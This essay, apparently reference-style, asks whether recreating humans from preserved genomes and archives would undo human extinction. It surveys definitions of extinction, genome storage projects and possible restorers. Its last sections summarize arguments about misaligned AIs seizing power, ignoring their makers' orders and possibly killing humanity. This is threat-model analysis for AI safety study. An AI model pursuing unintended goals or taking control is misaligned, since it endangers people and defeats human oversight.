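# Whether recreating humans from preserved genomes would undo human extinction

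## What it would mean to undo human extinction

Human extinction is the death of every member of the species *Homo sapiens*. People usually think of it as the one disaster with no recovery, because no humans would be left to rebuild. Several projects have nonetheless stored human genomes, texts and recordings in the hope that a later finder could use them to make humans again. The finder might be an artificial intelligence (AI), a species that evolves on Earth afterwards, or visitors from elsewhere. "Restoration" is a neutral word for producing new humans from a record after all humans have died, whatever those new beings turn out to be. The "restorer" is whoever does this.

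Suppose a pandemic kills every human being, but a vault survives with the complete genomes of several thousand people and a large library of books, films and music. The genomes are in digital form, on something like the glass "memory crystal" on which University of Southampton researchers have stored a human genome. Some machines also keep running, and ten thousand years later an AI descended from them opens the vault, builds embryos to match the genomes, brings them to term and raises the children. After a few centuries there are towns full of people who would pass unnoticed in a crowd today. If all of this works, what has the AI undone?

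### Genomes, clones and de-extinction

A genome is the full set of an organism's DNA, the long molecule that cells copy when they divide and use as a template for building proteins. The information lies in the order of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. One set of human chromosomes has about three billion of them. Most cells carry two sets in the nucleus, one from each parent. Mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, have their own much smaller loop of DNA, which children inherit from the mother's egg. Because only the order of the letters matters, a computer can store a genome as a text file. Using the file to recreate a person would require turning it back into DNA and getting that DNA to work in a cell.

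A clone is an organism with the same nuclear genome as another, its donor. To clone a mammal, biologists take the nucleus of a body cell, put it into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, and implant the embryo in a surrogate mother. They cloned Dolly the sheep this way in the 1990s. A clone is a separate animal from its donor. It develops from a new embryo and grows up in different surroundings, which affect how its genes are expressed. Its mitochondria come from the egg, so its DNA does not completely match the donor's. A genome also doesn't contain anything that the donor learned or remembered. Identical twins share a genome too, and nobody thinks that a dead twin lives on in her sister. If one of the genomes in the vault came from a woman called Ana, the AI can raise a girl with Ana's genome, but that would not bring Ana back to life.

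De-extinction means making living organisms that resemble, often genetically, members of an extinct species. The oldest technique is back-breeding, in which breeders select living animals for the traits of an ancestor. In the twentieth century, the brothers Heinz and Lutz Heck bred cattle for large horns, bulk and aggression to approximate the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, whose last known member died in Poland in 1627. Cloning comes closer to the original but needs a well-preserved cell. In 2003 researchers cloned a bucardo, an extinct subspecies of ibex, but the calf died soon after birth because of a lung deformity. With genome editing, biologists start from a living relative and change chosen genes. The company Colossal Biosciences used this method to make the three "dire wolf" pups it presented in 2025. It read dire wolf DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old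 ear bone, then edited grey wolf cells to produce similar traits, without splicing in any ancient DNA.

Restored humans fit none of these neatly. Back-breeding would not work, because the nearest living relatives would be chimpanzees and bonobos, which do not descend from humans. An AI could in principle edit a chimpanzee genome into a human one, but if it had complete human sequences, it would more likely synthesize the whole genome and then proceed much as in cloning. It would have one advantage over any mammoth project, because people recorded the sequences while they were alive, so it would not have to guess at stretches that had decayed in the ground.

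Successful de-extinction can resurrect a species, if the new animals belong to it, or produce replicas, such as Heck cattle, that are only very like its members. The difference hardly matters for many conservation projects. The biologist Beth Shapiro has written that most of them aim to produce "ecological proxies", animals that can fill the extinct species' role in its habitat. Nobody wants to bring humans back to fill an ecological role, so the difference between a resurrection and a replica may matter much more for them.

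### Four things that extinction ends

Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, whether or not humanity goes extinct. The difference seems to be that without extinction, other people survive them. So extinction involves more than a large number of deaths.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, separates Going Extinct, the process in which people suffer and die, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some philosophers think that only the process is bad. If nobody exists, they argue, then nobody suffers from humanity's absence, and people who never come to exist cannot be harmed by that. Torres does not discuss restoration, but on this view the AI in the running case has repaired none of the harm, however well its children fare, because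 everyone the pandemic killed is still dead.

A species ordinarily outlives each of its members because new ones replace the old, but in the running case that replacement stops for ten thousand years. Whether the AI's children belong to *Homo sapiens* depends on what makes an organism a member of a species and on whether a species can resume after a break. Those who regard a species as a single historical thing, with a beginning and an end, have reason to doubt that it can.

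Human culture can be lost while the species carries on. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, describes philosopher Johann Frick's case in which humans continue as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that an earlier one existed. Frick concludes that the species survives but much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. Finneron-Burns adds the case of a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason but leaves them alive. Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, finds the same kind of loss without extinction in the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*. Conversely, machines might go on composing and doing science without humans, and Finneron-Burns notes that anyone who defines humanity by its abilities and achievements has to say that humanity continues in that case.

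If the AI in the vault raised the children without ever opening the library, it would have produced Frick's case of a first generation with no past. If it spent the ten thousand years playing Bach to itself, some part of human culture may never have stopped. Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity requires human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that standard, raising healthy children would be a start but would not be enough to restore humanity.

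Extinction also prevents later generations from existing. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because only the second removes everyone who would have come later. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. At that rate, about 500 billion people would have lived during the ten thousand years the vault stayed shut. Those people will never exist, but the AI can create others later, possibly a great many. Whether that makes up for the loss depends on why the future mattered. Mogensen describes some philosophers who want there to be as many flourishing lives as possible and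 others who want to conserve something valuable that already exists.

Restoration could therefore undo one loss without undoing another. The AI might bring back the species without its culture, or fill the planet with happy people who are not *Homo sapiens*. Each loss needs its own test. The test for the species concerns membership and descent, the test for culture concerns what the new people inherit and can carry on, and the test for the missing future concerns how much welfare their lives contain. The deaths themselves need no test, because recreating humans from genomes would not bring back the people who died.

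### What "extinct" means

One argument holds that recreating an extinct species is impossible by definition. The philosopher Alastair Gunn set it out in 1991 using the moa, the large flightless birds that people hunted to extinction in New Zealand. Calling the moa extinct means that they used to exist and no longer do. Gunn observed that it may also mean that they can never exist again. If so, nobody can recreate an extinct species, much as nobody can meet a married bachelor. Gunn called this way of settling the question a "definitional stop".

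Defining extinction as permanent settles little beyond how to use the word. If the AI's children are members of *Homo sapiens* by every test, a defender of the definition must say that humans never went extinct and only seemed to. Biologists do sometimes have to say this about a species. The black-browed babbler went unseen for about 170 years, and many presumed it extinct, until a team found one in Borneo in 2020. But babblers were living in the forest all that time, whereas in the AI case no human being is alive anywhere for ten thousand years. Saying "not extinct after all" of both species leaves out the only interesting difference between them.

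Defining extinction as permanent also creates a practical problem, because nobody can declare a species extinct while it might still return. For most extinct animals, DNA decay resolves this, since their DNA is unreadable after a couple of million years at most. But a digital genome can last as long as someone or something keeps copying it, so human extinction might stay unconfirmed for as long as a single copy survived.

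Extinction can be defined in two ways without referring to the future. Oxford Dictionaries, as quoted by the World Economic Forum (2019), defined an extinct species as one "having no living members". Finneron-Burns writes that when scientists declare a species extinct, they mean that its last individual has died. *Human extinction*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a definition close to the second, "the destruction of all members", and doesn't mention permanence.

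Dormant seeds show the difference between defining a species as extinct when it has no living members and defining it as extinct when its last member has died. In 2012 Svetlana Yashina and colleagues reported that they had grown fertile plants from fruit tissue of the narrow-leafed campion, a small flower, after some 30,000 years in the Siberian permafrost. The campion still grows in Siberia, but suppose every growing plant had died and only dormant seeds remained. If dormant seeds do not count as living, the campion would be extinct by the first definition. It would not be extinct by the second, because its last member would not have died. The second answer is surely right, since a gardener who sows a packet of seeds does not bring anything back from extinction.

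Frozen embryos are the closest human equivalent of seeds. If a freezer of viable embryos outlasted the pandemic, and if an embryo counts as a member of the species, then the last human has not yet died, and the AI that thaws them is continuing the species after a long pause. Frozen skin cells are harder to classify. Ben Novak, who works on reviving the passenger pigeon, has suggested that single cells still capable of giving rise to an organism could count as members of a "torpid" species, though this is a very loose use of "member". A digital genome is neither living nor dormant, because it is only a description of dead people's DNA. If the vault holds only digital genomes, humans are extinct during the ten thousand years by either definition.

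The definitions part again when the children arrive, even if everyone agrees that the children are *Homo sapiens*:

| Meaning of "extinct" | During the ten thousand years | After the restoration |
|---|---|---|
| No living members | Extinct | No longer extinct |
| The last member has died | Extinct, as far as anyone can tell | Never extinct, if "last" means last ever |
| Gone entirely and forever | Nobody can know yet | Never extinct |

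Only the top row describes something that a restorer could undo. If we count dormant members as living, so that it classifies seeds correctly, it is the most useful of the three rows for judging a restoration.

### Terminal and final extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, whether or not it has successors. Final extinction is terminal extinction with no successors. Normative extinction happens if there are successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

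A species that disappears and comes back is none of these. In the peer-reviewed 2025 article, Torres again gives the usual meaning of human extinction as the species vanishing "entirely and forever", so a successful resurrection would show that human extinction had not happened. In an earlier comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, however, Torres broke terminal extinction into three conditions: the population falls to zero, it stays at zero forever, and humans leave no successors. (By 2023 Torres had moved the last condition to final extinction.) The running case meets the first condition but not the second.

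The answer changes if the AI's children turn out to be replicas. *Homo sapiens* is then gone for good and terminal extinction has happened, whether or not there are towns. Final extinction has not happened, because Torres counts anything that comes after humans as a successor, which includes both the replicas and the AI. Torres makes this point about an AI that kills everyone, which would be a successor simply by outlasting its victims, but it applies equally to an AI that had no part in the pandemic. If such an AI restores humans, there was no final extinction to reverse, even before it opened the vault.

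Some writers would go further and deny that humanity had ended at all. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them. If the AI that looked after the vault in the running case is a moral agent, then humanity, by Ord's definition, existed throughout the ten thousand years.

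## What has been stored, and what a usable record would need

In the running case, the AI opened a vault containing a large library and the genomes of several thousand people, all still readable after ten thousand years. Real archives already come close to that durability, but most of those that include a digital human genome hold the genomes of only one or two people.

### The Southampton crystal

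Peter Kazansky's group at the University of Southampton stores data in a disc that it calls a "5D memory crystal", although the material is a glass equivalent to fused quartz. A laser fires extremely short pulses into the disc and leaves marks with features as small as 20 nanometres. The marks change how polarized light, whose waves all vibrate in one direction, travels through the glass. Kazansky explained in Technology Networks' *5D Memory Crystal Could Preserve Human DNA for Billions of Years* that the laser's polarization sets each mark's axis and the laser's intensity sets the mark's strength. Those two properties and the mark's position in three dimensions make up the five "dimensions".

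The team wrote the genome using four directions of the axis, one for each DNA letter. A finder who worked out the code could read the sequence mark by mark, with no file format to decipher. The disc holds Kazansky's own DNA data and the public reference genome, the standard sequence that geneticists compare others against. According to the University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on ‘everlasting’ memory crystal* (2024), each of the roughly three billion letters was sequenced 150 times to make sure it was in the right place.

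The largest discs hold up to 360 terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes). The university says they will lose no data for billions of years and can withstand temperatures up to 1,000 °C, impacts of up to 10 tons per square centimetre and long exposure to cosmic radiation. The lifetime must be an extrapolation, because nobody can test it directly. But even if it were a thousand times too long, the glass would still easily outlast the ten thousand years of the running case.

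The disc's storage site will probably fail long before the glass does. The disc is in the Memory of Mankind archive, in a salt mine at Hallstatt, Austria. Kazansky expects the salt to close around the disc as the mountain shifts and keep it safe for millions of years, but *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the archive's expected life as one million years. The closed salt would also leave no opening for anyone to notice. The archive hands out tokens with maps to the site, but Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that the tokens would survive for millions of years.

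The team engraved a picture key above the data for a finder who shares no language with us. It shows hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and nitrogen, then the structure of the four DNA bases, their places in the double helix, and how genes sit in a chromosome that can go into a cell. Drawings of a man and a woman, in the style of the plaques on NASA's Pioneer spacecraft, indicate the species. A competent chemist of any species might recognise the molecules, but reading the letters would take an instrument that can measure polarized light at a microscopic scale. Thomas Heinis, a data researcher at Imperial College London who had no part in the work, called it "super impressive" but doubted that the larger vision was viable, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In case humans go extinct this memory crystal will store our genome*.

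In its announcement of the disc, the University of Southampton acknowledges that nobody can yet make a human, a plant or an animal from genetic information alone. It cites the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team made in 2010 as a precedent. Kazansky points out that such work puts the synthesized DNA into an existing cell, and the disc cannot supply one.

### A plan for 100 million years

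Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study global catastrophes, have the most detailed plan for a record that a non-human finder could use. They expect a new technological civilization that could find the record to arise either around 10,000 years from now, built by the descendants of human survivors, or around 100 million years from now, built by a different animal lineage. They think a date in between is less likely, because it would take a catastrophe that killed humans but spared the other great apes. Complex life has perhaps 600 million years left before carbon dioxide falls too low to support it, so another intelligent species would have time to evolve.

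Only the later date involves extinction. Survivors who dig up a library in 10,000 years don't need stored genomes, because they can still have children. An AI like the one in the running case doesn't fit either date, because it doesn't have to evolve. It could open the vault after ten years or ten thousand, so a record meant for it could be much less durable than one meant for a species that has yet to evolve.

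Turchin and Denkenberger think underground bunkers would be enough for the nearer date, since they should last about as long as caves, roughly a million years. They choose the Moon for the later one because erosion and plate tectonics destroy most things on Earth over such periods. Micrometeorites wear away as little as 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres of the lunar surface per million years, or 2 to 4 centimetres in 100 million. Larger stones are a bigger danger. By their estimate, a one-kilogram meteorite hits any given ten-metre square about once in 25 million years, with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Debris from nearby hits can also do damage, so they expect a lander on the open surface to last about 10 million years. A capsule several metres down would probably be safe from stones of that size.

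A buried capsule is useless if nobody knows where to dig, and Turchin and Denkenberger call the beacon marking the site the most important part of the message. They want whoever lives on Earth by then to see it early, while the message's warnings about global risks can still help. Their main idea is to crash projectiles into the near side of the Moon in a pattern that points to the site. The craters would have to be about 500 metres across to be visible through a telescope with a one-metre mirror, and making each one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousand tons. One-ton projectiles would make craters 5 to 10 metres across, which people probably wouldn't notice before they had spacecraft and could easily miss even then. Spent Apollo rocket stages left craters about 40 metres wide, and people found one of these only in 2016, although they already knew it existed.

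Cheaper suggestions include trenches, stone walls that cast long shadows at sunset, and aluminium foil that would show up on radar. If the record lies in a polar crater, out of sight from Earth, it needs one marker near the equator with directions to the crater and another in the crater itself.

The message would open with pictures and films for learning a human language, followed by a case that recreating humans is safe and worthwhile. It would then provide DNA from hundreds of people, both as digital sequences and as small dried samples. Turchin and Denkenberger want the samples because the machinery of living cells may change in 100 million years, and the finder would need to see how human cells worked. The cultural part would contain books, scientific data, films, a snapshot of the internet and recordings of how people raise children.

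They would also put a recorder on the Moon to save perhaps 100 kilobytes of news from Earth each day, so that the finder could learn how humanity died. If the transmissions stopped, the machine would drop its disc into a hole and bury it.

### What fits in 100 gigabytes

Turchin and Denkenberger set the minimum size of the message at about 100 gigabytes. A computer needs two bits to tell four letters apart:

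3 billion letters × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes.

Turchin and Denkenberger give a figure of about 700 megabytes, which covers one set of chromosomes. A person's two sets take 1.5 gigabytes when stored in full, so 100 gigabytes would hold the genomes of 66 people if it held no books.

Storing only the differences between people takes far less space. Any two people's DNA is about 99.9% the same, so once the disc holds one full reference sequence, each further set needs only a list of the roughly three million places where it differs. Each entry takes 34 bits, 32 for the position in the genome and two for the letter found there. That comes to about 13 megabytes a set, or 26 megabytes a person, nearly sixty times less than storing the full sequences. Missing, extra and rearranged stretches take up more room, but people share most of their variants, so listing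 each variant once would save further space.

At 26 megabytes each, a thousand genomes take up 26 gigabytes. The 1000 Genomes Project has already published the genomes of 3,202 people from 26 populations, which would take up a little over 80 gigabytes by this method. Public data could therefore supply the genetic half of the vault in the running case today, and it would fit on a single disc.

The library is harder to fit. Suppose a disc with the minimum capacity of 100 gigabytes carries the reference sequence, the genomes of a thousand people, the text of the English Wikipedia (about 10 gigabytes) and 50,000 books at a megabyte each. That leaves about 13 gigabytes. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, allow 2 gigabytes for a film, so there is room for six. The disc would hold a decent founding population and a good town library but hardly any video, which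 is a problem because the plan depends on film to teach language and childcare. Halving the number of people would add only six or seven films. A bigger disc would be a better solution, and the largest Southampton crystals could in principle hold 3,600 times the minimum.

### Sequence, tissue, cells and embryos

A finder could do more with a frozen embryo than with a text file, but the text file lasts far longer.

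| Record | What survives in it | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Digital sequence in glass | The order of the DNA letters | Billions of years, by the makers' estimate |
| Dried or chemically fixed tissue | Broken DNA and some cell structure | Up to about two million years in frozen ground, perhaps 100 million in the coldest lunar craters |
| Frozen cells | Whole cells with intact DNA | Several thousand years before radiation kills them |
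| Frozen embryos | A human organism at the start of development | The same, though births so far have come after about thirty years at most |

Turchin and Denkenberger were unsure in 2018 whether the published human sequence was good enough to rebuild a person from. Part of that worry has gone, because geneticists in 2022 filled in the roughly 8% of the genome that the Human Genome Project had left unread. But the sequence still leaves out the rest of the cell and the epigenetic marks, which are chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes a cell uses.

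Dried blood keeps some of that, but its DNA is damaged. The oldest DNA that anyone has convincingly read is about two million years old and comes from frozen ground in Greenland. Nova Spivack, a co-founder of the Arch Mission Foundation, a non-profit that sends archives into space, said in Scientific American's *DNA-Coded “Lunar Library” Aims to Preserve Civilization for Millennia* that DNA doesn't degrade over millions of years and that amber had preserved some from the time of the dinosaurs. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the reports of such finds. Dried tissue might well last ten thousand years in a vault, but to last 100 million it would need extreme cold.

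The storage temperature needed depends on how much damage a restorer could tolerate. Turchin and Denkenberger want 100 million years of storage to do no more chemical harm than one minute at body temperature, which means slowing reactions down about 50 trillion times. By their estimate, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C or 77 kelvin (K, degrees above absolute zero), slows them 700 trillion times. Decay is a hundred times faster at about ten degrees warmer, so the ground near the lunar poles, typically around 100 K, is not cold enough. Nor is Shackleton, at 88 to 90 K, the south polar crater they recommend because its cold and possible ice would attract later explorers. Some permanently shadowed craters near the south pole are cold enough, at 35 K, as is Hermite, near the north pole, at 26 K.

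The one-minute limit is stricter than reading DNA requires. By the same figures, 100 million years in Shackleton would do about as much chemical damage as half an hour at body temperature, and forensic laboratories get good DNA from bodies days after death.

Radiation is a worse problem, because cold doesn't stop it and frozen cells cannot repair themselves. Natural background radiation on Earth delivers about a thousandth of a gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) a year, and a few gray kill most dividing human cells. After several thousand years in an ordinary freezer, embryos would probably be dead, even if the liquid nitrogen had never run out. In the running case, the AI would probably be unable to revive its embryos unless the vault was deep enough to block most outside radiation.

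Burial cannot shield tissue from its own radioactivity. A tiny fraction of all potassium is radioactive potassium-40, which gives the human body roughly 0.00017 gray a year, or about 17,000 gray over 100 million years. Turchin and Denkenberger see little hope that biological samples would remain viable for so long, even at −245 °C, but they think a finder could still learn from analysing them. A rough calculation supports the second point. Radiobiologists usually estimate about 40 complete breaks in the DNA of each cell per gray. At that rate, the DNA would be left in pieces averaging about 9,000 letters, with smaller damage within them, and geneticists assembled the Neanderthal genome from much shorter pieces.

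Frozen material also needs somewhere that stays cold unattended, such as the Moon's shadowed craters. A tank of liquid nitrogen on Earth boils dry within weeks or months if nobody refills it. In 2021, Jekan Thanga of the University of Arizona and his students proposed a solar-powered "lunar ark" that would keep seeds, spores, sperm and eggs from 6.7 million species in the Moon's lava tubes. They estimated that delivering the samples would take about 250 rocket launches. Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that even a radio transmitter on the Moon would last no more than several hundred years, so an ark that relies on machinery would need people to maintain it.

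### What has reached the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to begin with small discs on landers already going to the Moon. In 2018 companies were quoting £1.2 million to £1.5 million per kilogram for delivery. A commercial 100-gigabyte archival disc weighs 20 grams and costs about $20, so they budgeted around $1 million for a payload of up to a kilogram, and several million for a programme of many copies. They called the chance that a single small message would lead to a restoration "minuscule", because most such messages would be lost. A dedicated lander with a drill, some time after 2030, could easily cost $1 billion. A lunar colony that could dig a proper vault would cost from $10 billion to more than $1 trillion.

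Delivery prices were still similar in 2021, when NASA agreed to pay Firefly Aerospace $93.3 million to land about 94 kilograms of instruments, or roughly $1 million a kilogram. Larger spacecraft may lower the price. *Japanese company books 1,100 pounds of cargo space on SpaceX Starship mission* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the Moon-lander company ispace has booked space for about 500 kilograms, enough for 25,000 of the archival discs.

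The Arch Mission Foundation has sent several archives into space and lost some of them. Its first lunar library contained 30 million pages, as well as hair and blood from 25 people, preserved in resin. It crashed with the Israeli lander Beresheet in 2019, but the foundation's *Our Missions* says it is probably intact. The second library flew on the lander Peregrine in January 2024, along with a Memory of Mankind archive. Peregrine leaked propellant and fell back into Earth's atmosphere ten days after launch, according to The Planetary Society's *CLPS*. A third library, etched in nickel, landed in February 2024, but it had no DNA archives.

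The Arch Mission Foundation has put more work than the Southampton team into helping a finder who knows no human language. Its *Featured Content* describes a primer that ties about a million basic concepts to pictures, links those to words in five languages, and builds up to encyclopedias and the technical standards needed to read the digital files.

A complete digital human genome has been on the Moon since 2 March 2025. Firefly's Blue Ghost lander carried it there in the "Pyramid", a palm-sized aluminium capsule from the company LifeShip. George Mason University's *Mason scientist, Anamaria Berea orchestrates Moon-based 'message in a bottle'* lists contents including the genome etched in ceramic, seeds from 100 plant species, the code for a language model meant to talk to explorers, and a 24-minute film of daily life around the world. LifeShip's founder, Ben Haldeman, says the archive could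 last a billion years. But the Pyramid is exposed on the lunar surface, above one of the lander's legs, and by Turchin and Denkenberger's estimate it would last about 10 million years there. That is long enough for an AI that arrives in ten thousand years, but not for a species that needs 100 million years to evolve.

The French-led project Sanctuary on the Moon plans to send two genomes, a man's and a woman's. CNRS News' *Reaching for the Moon for the sake of humanity* (2024) describes a 1.4-kilogram capsule with 24 sapphire discs, four of them for the genomes, on a NASA-backed mission scheduled for 2027. Most of the data will be images that a finder could see with the naked eye or a simple magnifying glass. Each disc has room for up to seven billion pixels. If a pixel stores one bit, a disc holds one full set of chromosomes. Each person has two sets, so two people fill all four discs. Storing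 only the differences between genomes would fit about thirty people on a disc, but the finder would have to work out the compression scheme as well as the genetic code.

LifeShip also plans to send a genome in ceramic to an asteroid, along with a memory crystal made by SPhotonix, a Southampton spin-out. StorageNewsletter's *LifeShip and SPhotonix to Send 5D Memory Crystal to an Asteroid* (2026) gave a target date of November 2026, but AstroForge, the company building the spacecraft, now advertises a 2027 launch.

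Such delays are normal. Turchin and Denkenberger expected about two Moon landers a year, including a Blue Origin craft in 2020. Foust's *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (2026) reported in late October that none of the four American robotic landers planned for 2026 had launched, including Blue Origin's. Griffin-1, also one of the four, is due to carry another Arch dataset to the Moon's south polar region. In early November its owner was still aiming to launch in late 2026, but sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026) reports that a NASA official's slides listed January 2027 as the earliest launch date.

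Ezell and colleagues design their archive for people who already live on the Moon, which avoids the problem of a distant finder. Lasers on Earth would keep sending it new books, research and films, along with a record of any disaster as it unfolded. The settlers would use the archive to rebuild, and they could repair and upgrade its equipment, so no part would need to last millions of years. But humans are not extinct while the settlers are alive, and if they die too, nobody will be left to maintain or read the archive.

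## Who would carry out the restoration, and why they might not

The AI in the running case found the vault, could read the files, had the means to turn them into children, and wanted to do it. Any other restorer would have to meet the same four conditions, and each likely candidate would struggle with at least one.

### An AI left in charge

People could try to build the restorer in advance, as a custodian AI instructed to make new humans if humanity died out. Its makers could give it the location of the record and the languages needed to read it. Staying in working order would be much harder for it. Unattended machinery would fail long before ten thousand years had passed, so a custodian that waited that long would have to make its own spare parts, which would mean running mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. It could avoid the wait by starting as soon as the pandemic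 ended, but then it would need all of its abilities, including the biological ones, almost from the day the last person died.

An AI capable of restoring humanity could have helped more by keeping a few hundred people alive in sealed shelters, with restoration as a fallback in case the disease got in. Building it would also be risky, because an AI that can run an economy alone might be able to take control of one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that nobody yet knows how to make such an AI care about people. An AI that did not care might ignore its orders, or follow them in a way its makers would have hated, for instance by keeping human cells alive in a dish.

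The AI in the running case outlived humanity and may have all the know-how and factories it needs to restore humans, but nobody told it to. It would do so only if it had its own reasons to want them back.

### A species that has yet to evolve

If powerful AI survives us, a new species may never get the chance to build a civilization. Turchin and Denkenberger reason that if a new civilization does arise on Earth, humans probably died out before building such an AI.

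In Wiblin and Harris's *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (2019), a podcast interview, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a disaster that kills every animal larger than a lizard. He guesses that lizards would more likely than not produce a spacefaring civilization in the time that life on Earth has left. But he thinks most disasters that could kill all humans today would also destroy most of the ecosystem. His exceptions include some kinds of bioterrorism, so the running case, which involves a pandemic, leaves more hope than most for a later species.

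Such a finder would start with no human language and perhaps few human concepts. Christiano suggests sending a lexicon of perhaps 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempts at a definition. He expects the finder to treat decoding it as the most interesting academic project in the world. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, is less sure, and suspects that philosophy and religion would be harder to explain than a steam engine. A restorer would need technical knowledge to build an embryo, and some understanding of human philosophy and religion to decide whether to build one.

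The finder might also have to wait a long time before it could act. Christiano thinks humans could have found such a message at least a century ago, but they still couldn't use a genome in it to restore anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a later civilization to attempt restoration only once it has powerful AI and can be sure that the message contains no dangerous code.

Christiano wouldn't ask the lizards to bring anyone back. If humans were gone, he would be pleased for lizards to take over, and he wants the message to help them avoid extinction. He would tell them which technologies turned out well and warn them about badly designed AI. He first budgeted $10 million for the project and later thought $100 million more realistic. In *Estate Planning for Humanity*, the technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins also proposes an archive for a species that might become intelligent in 50 million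 years, and he thinks its finders would be very grateful. He wants them to learn what humans knew and what happened to humanity, but he doesn't ask them to recreate humans. If only one of these messages survived, and no others did, its finders might never learn that anyone had wanted to be restored.

### Visitors from elsewhere

Visitors from another star would probably have better technology than ours, but they are unlikely to arrive at the right time. Hawkins compares the galaxy to a party. If it has been able to support intelligent life for ten billion years, and humans last ten thousand years as a technological species, humans are like guests who stay at a six-hour party for a fiftieth of a second. Almost everyone else will have left or not yet arrived. A record improves the odds by outlasting humans. One that lasted a billion years would be at the party for 36 minutes.

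The visitors would have more to learn than a later species on Earth. Any descendant of today's animals would have cells that work much like ours and might find living mammals whose eggs it could study or adapt, while the visitors might never have seen DNA. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that visitors could arrive after Earth had become lifeless, so they suggest placing some records far from the Sun, which will eventually swell into a red giant. Whoever found one of these distant records would have to provide the new humans with a place to live as well as bodies.

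### Restoration as a fair exchange

Restoring humans would be a lot of trouble for a stranger, but Turchin and Denkenberger say it would be a fair return for what we had left behind. The finder would get everything in the message, and the most useful part would be an account of how a technological civilization died and how it had tried to save itself. In return, humans would escape extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger call this an "acausal" deal, meaning that the two sides can't negotiate, and each does its part because it expects the other to do the same.

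They compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating. They admit that the finder could cheat by using the data and restoring no one. The problem looks worse when written out formally. Let *b* be what the information is worth to the finder, *c* the value of the resources needed to make humans, and *v* whatever value the finder places on having humans around or keeping its side of the deal.

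If it restores humans, it gets *b* + *v* − *c*.

If it doesn't, it gets *b*.

The finder gains from restoring humans only if *v* is greater than *c*. The value of the information cancels out, because the finder has it either way. A better encyclopedia would therefore give the finder more reason to restore humans only if it made the finder more grateful or more interested in us.

The senders would find it difficult to hold something back until the humans were alive, because new humans grown from genomes would not remember any password, and a finder able to make humans could probably break most locks. Turchin and Denkenberger instead want the most useful warnings placed first, so that the finder can act on them immediately. They hope that an early discovery would make the finder grateful. But the finder would benefit long before it could recreate humans, perhaps centuries before, and the generation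 with the laboratories to do it might not feel much gratitude for advice that had helped its ancestors.

The acausal part of the argument is meant to close this gap. Philosophers discuss a similar problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he can tell from your face that you will pay him when you get there. Once in town, you could keep your money, but the driver would have left you behind if you were the kind of person who would do that. A finder who applied this reasoning would restore humans because otherwise there would have been no message. But nobody alive today can tell whether a species that doesn't exist yet would restore humans. People will send discs to the Moon whether or not the eventual finder would do so, and the finder will know that.

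The finder may also be concerned about its own extinction. If it hopes a later civilization will restore it, it has a reason to support the custom of restoration, and it could write in its own message that it had restored humans. That reason is weak, but restoration might take only a small share of the resources of a civilization much richer than ours.

In their message, Turchin and Denkenberger would argue that bringing humans back is safe, that humans very much want it, that it would benefit the finder, and that it would be fair. The safety claim is awkward because the message also has to explain how humans died. If they killed themselves with a virus they had made, the finder will wonder what they might do if brought back. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that the finder should wait until it is more advanced than humans were, when they would presumably be less of a threat.

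It is also hard to show that humans want to be restored. The volunteers of the 1000 Genomes Project, whose sequences could fill the vault, gave their DNA for research, and nobody asked them about restoration. The finder would already have the library, and children raised from the genomes would know only what it taught them, so the benefit to the finder would be the chance to study living humans or enjoy their company. Even a finder that accepted all four claims might hold back for the children's sake. Turchin and Denkenberger compare its position to ours with Neanderthals, whom people hesitate to recreate partly because they might suffer in a world they are not adapted to.

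### Would a hostile AI leave anyone alive?

An AI that took over the world would already have our books and our DNA sequences, so we would have nothing to offer it in exchange for restoring us. It would have to care about humans at least a little, or deal with someone else who did. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He supposes that they have seized effectively all power, and argues that a very slight concern for humans might be enough for them to keep people alive in the first place.

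Greenblatt expects that if those AIs cared nothing for humans, their industry would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But protecting people would probably delay that industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs could eventually use the resources of many galaxies, so he estimates that the delay would lose them well under a billionth of everything they would ever have. Keeping people only as uploads, which are brains scanned and run on computers, might take more like a trillionth.

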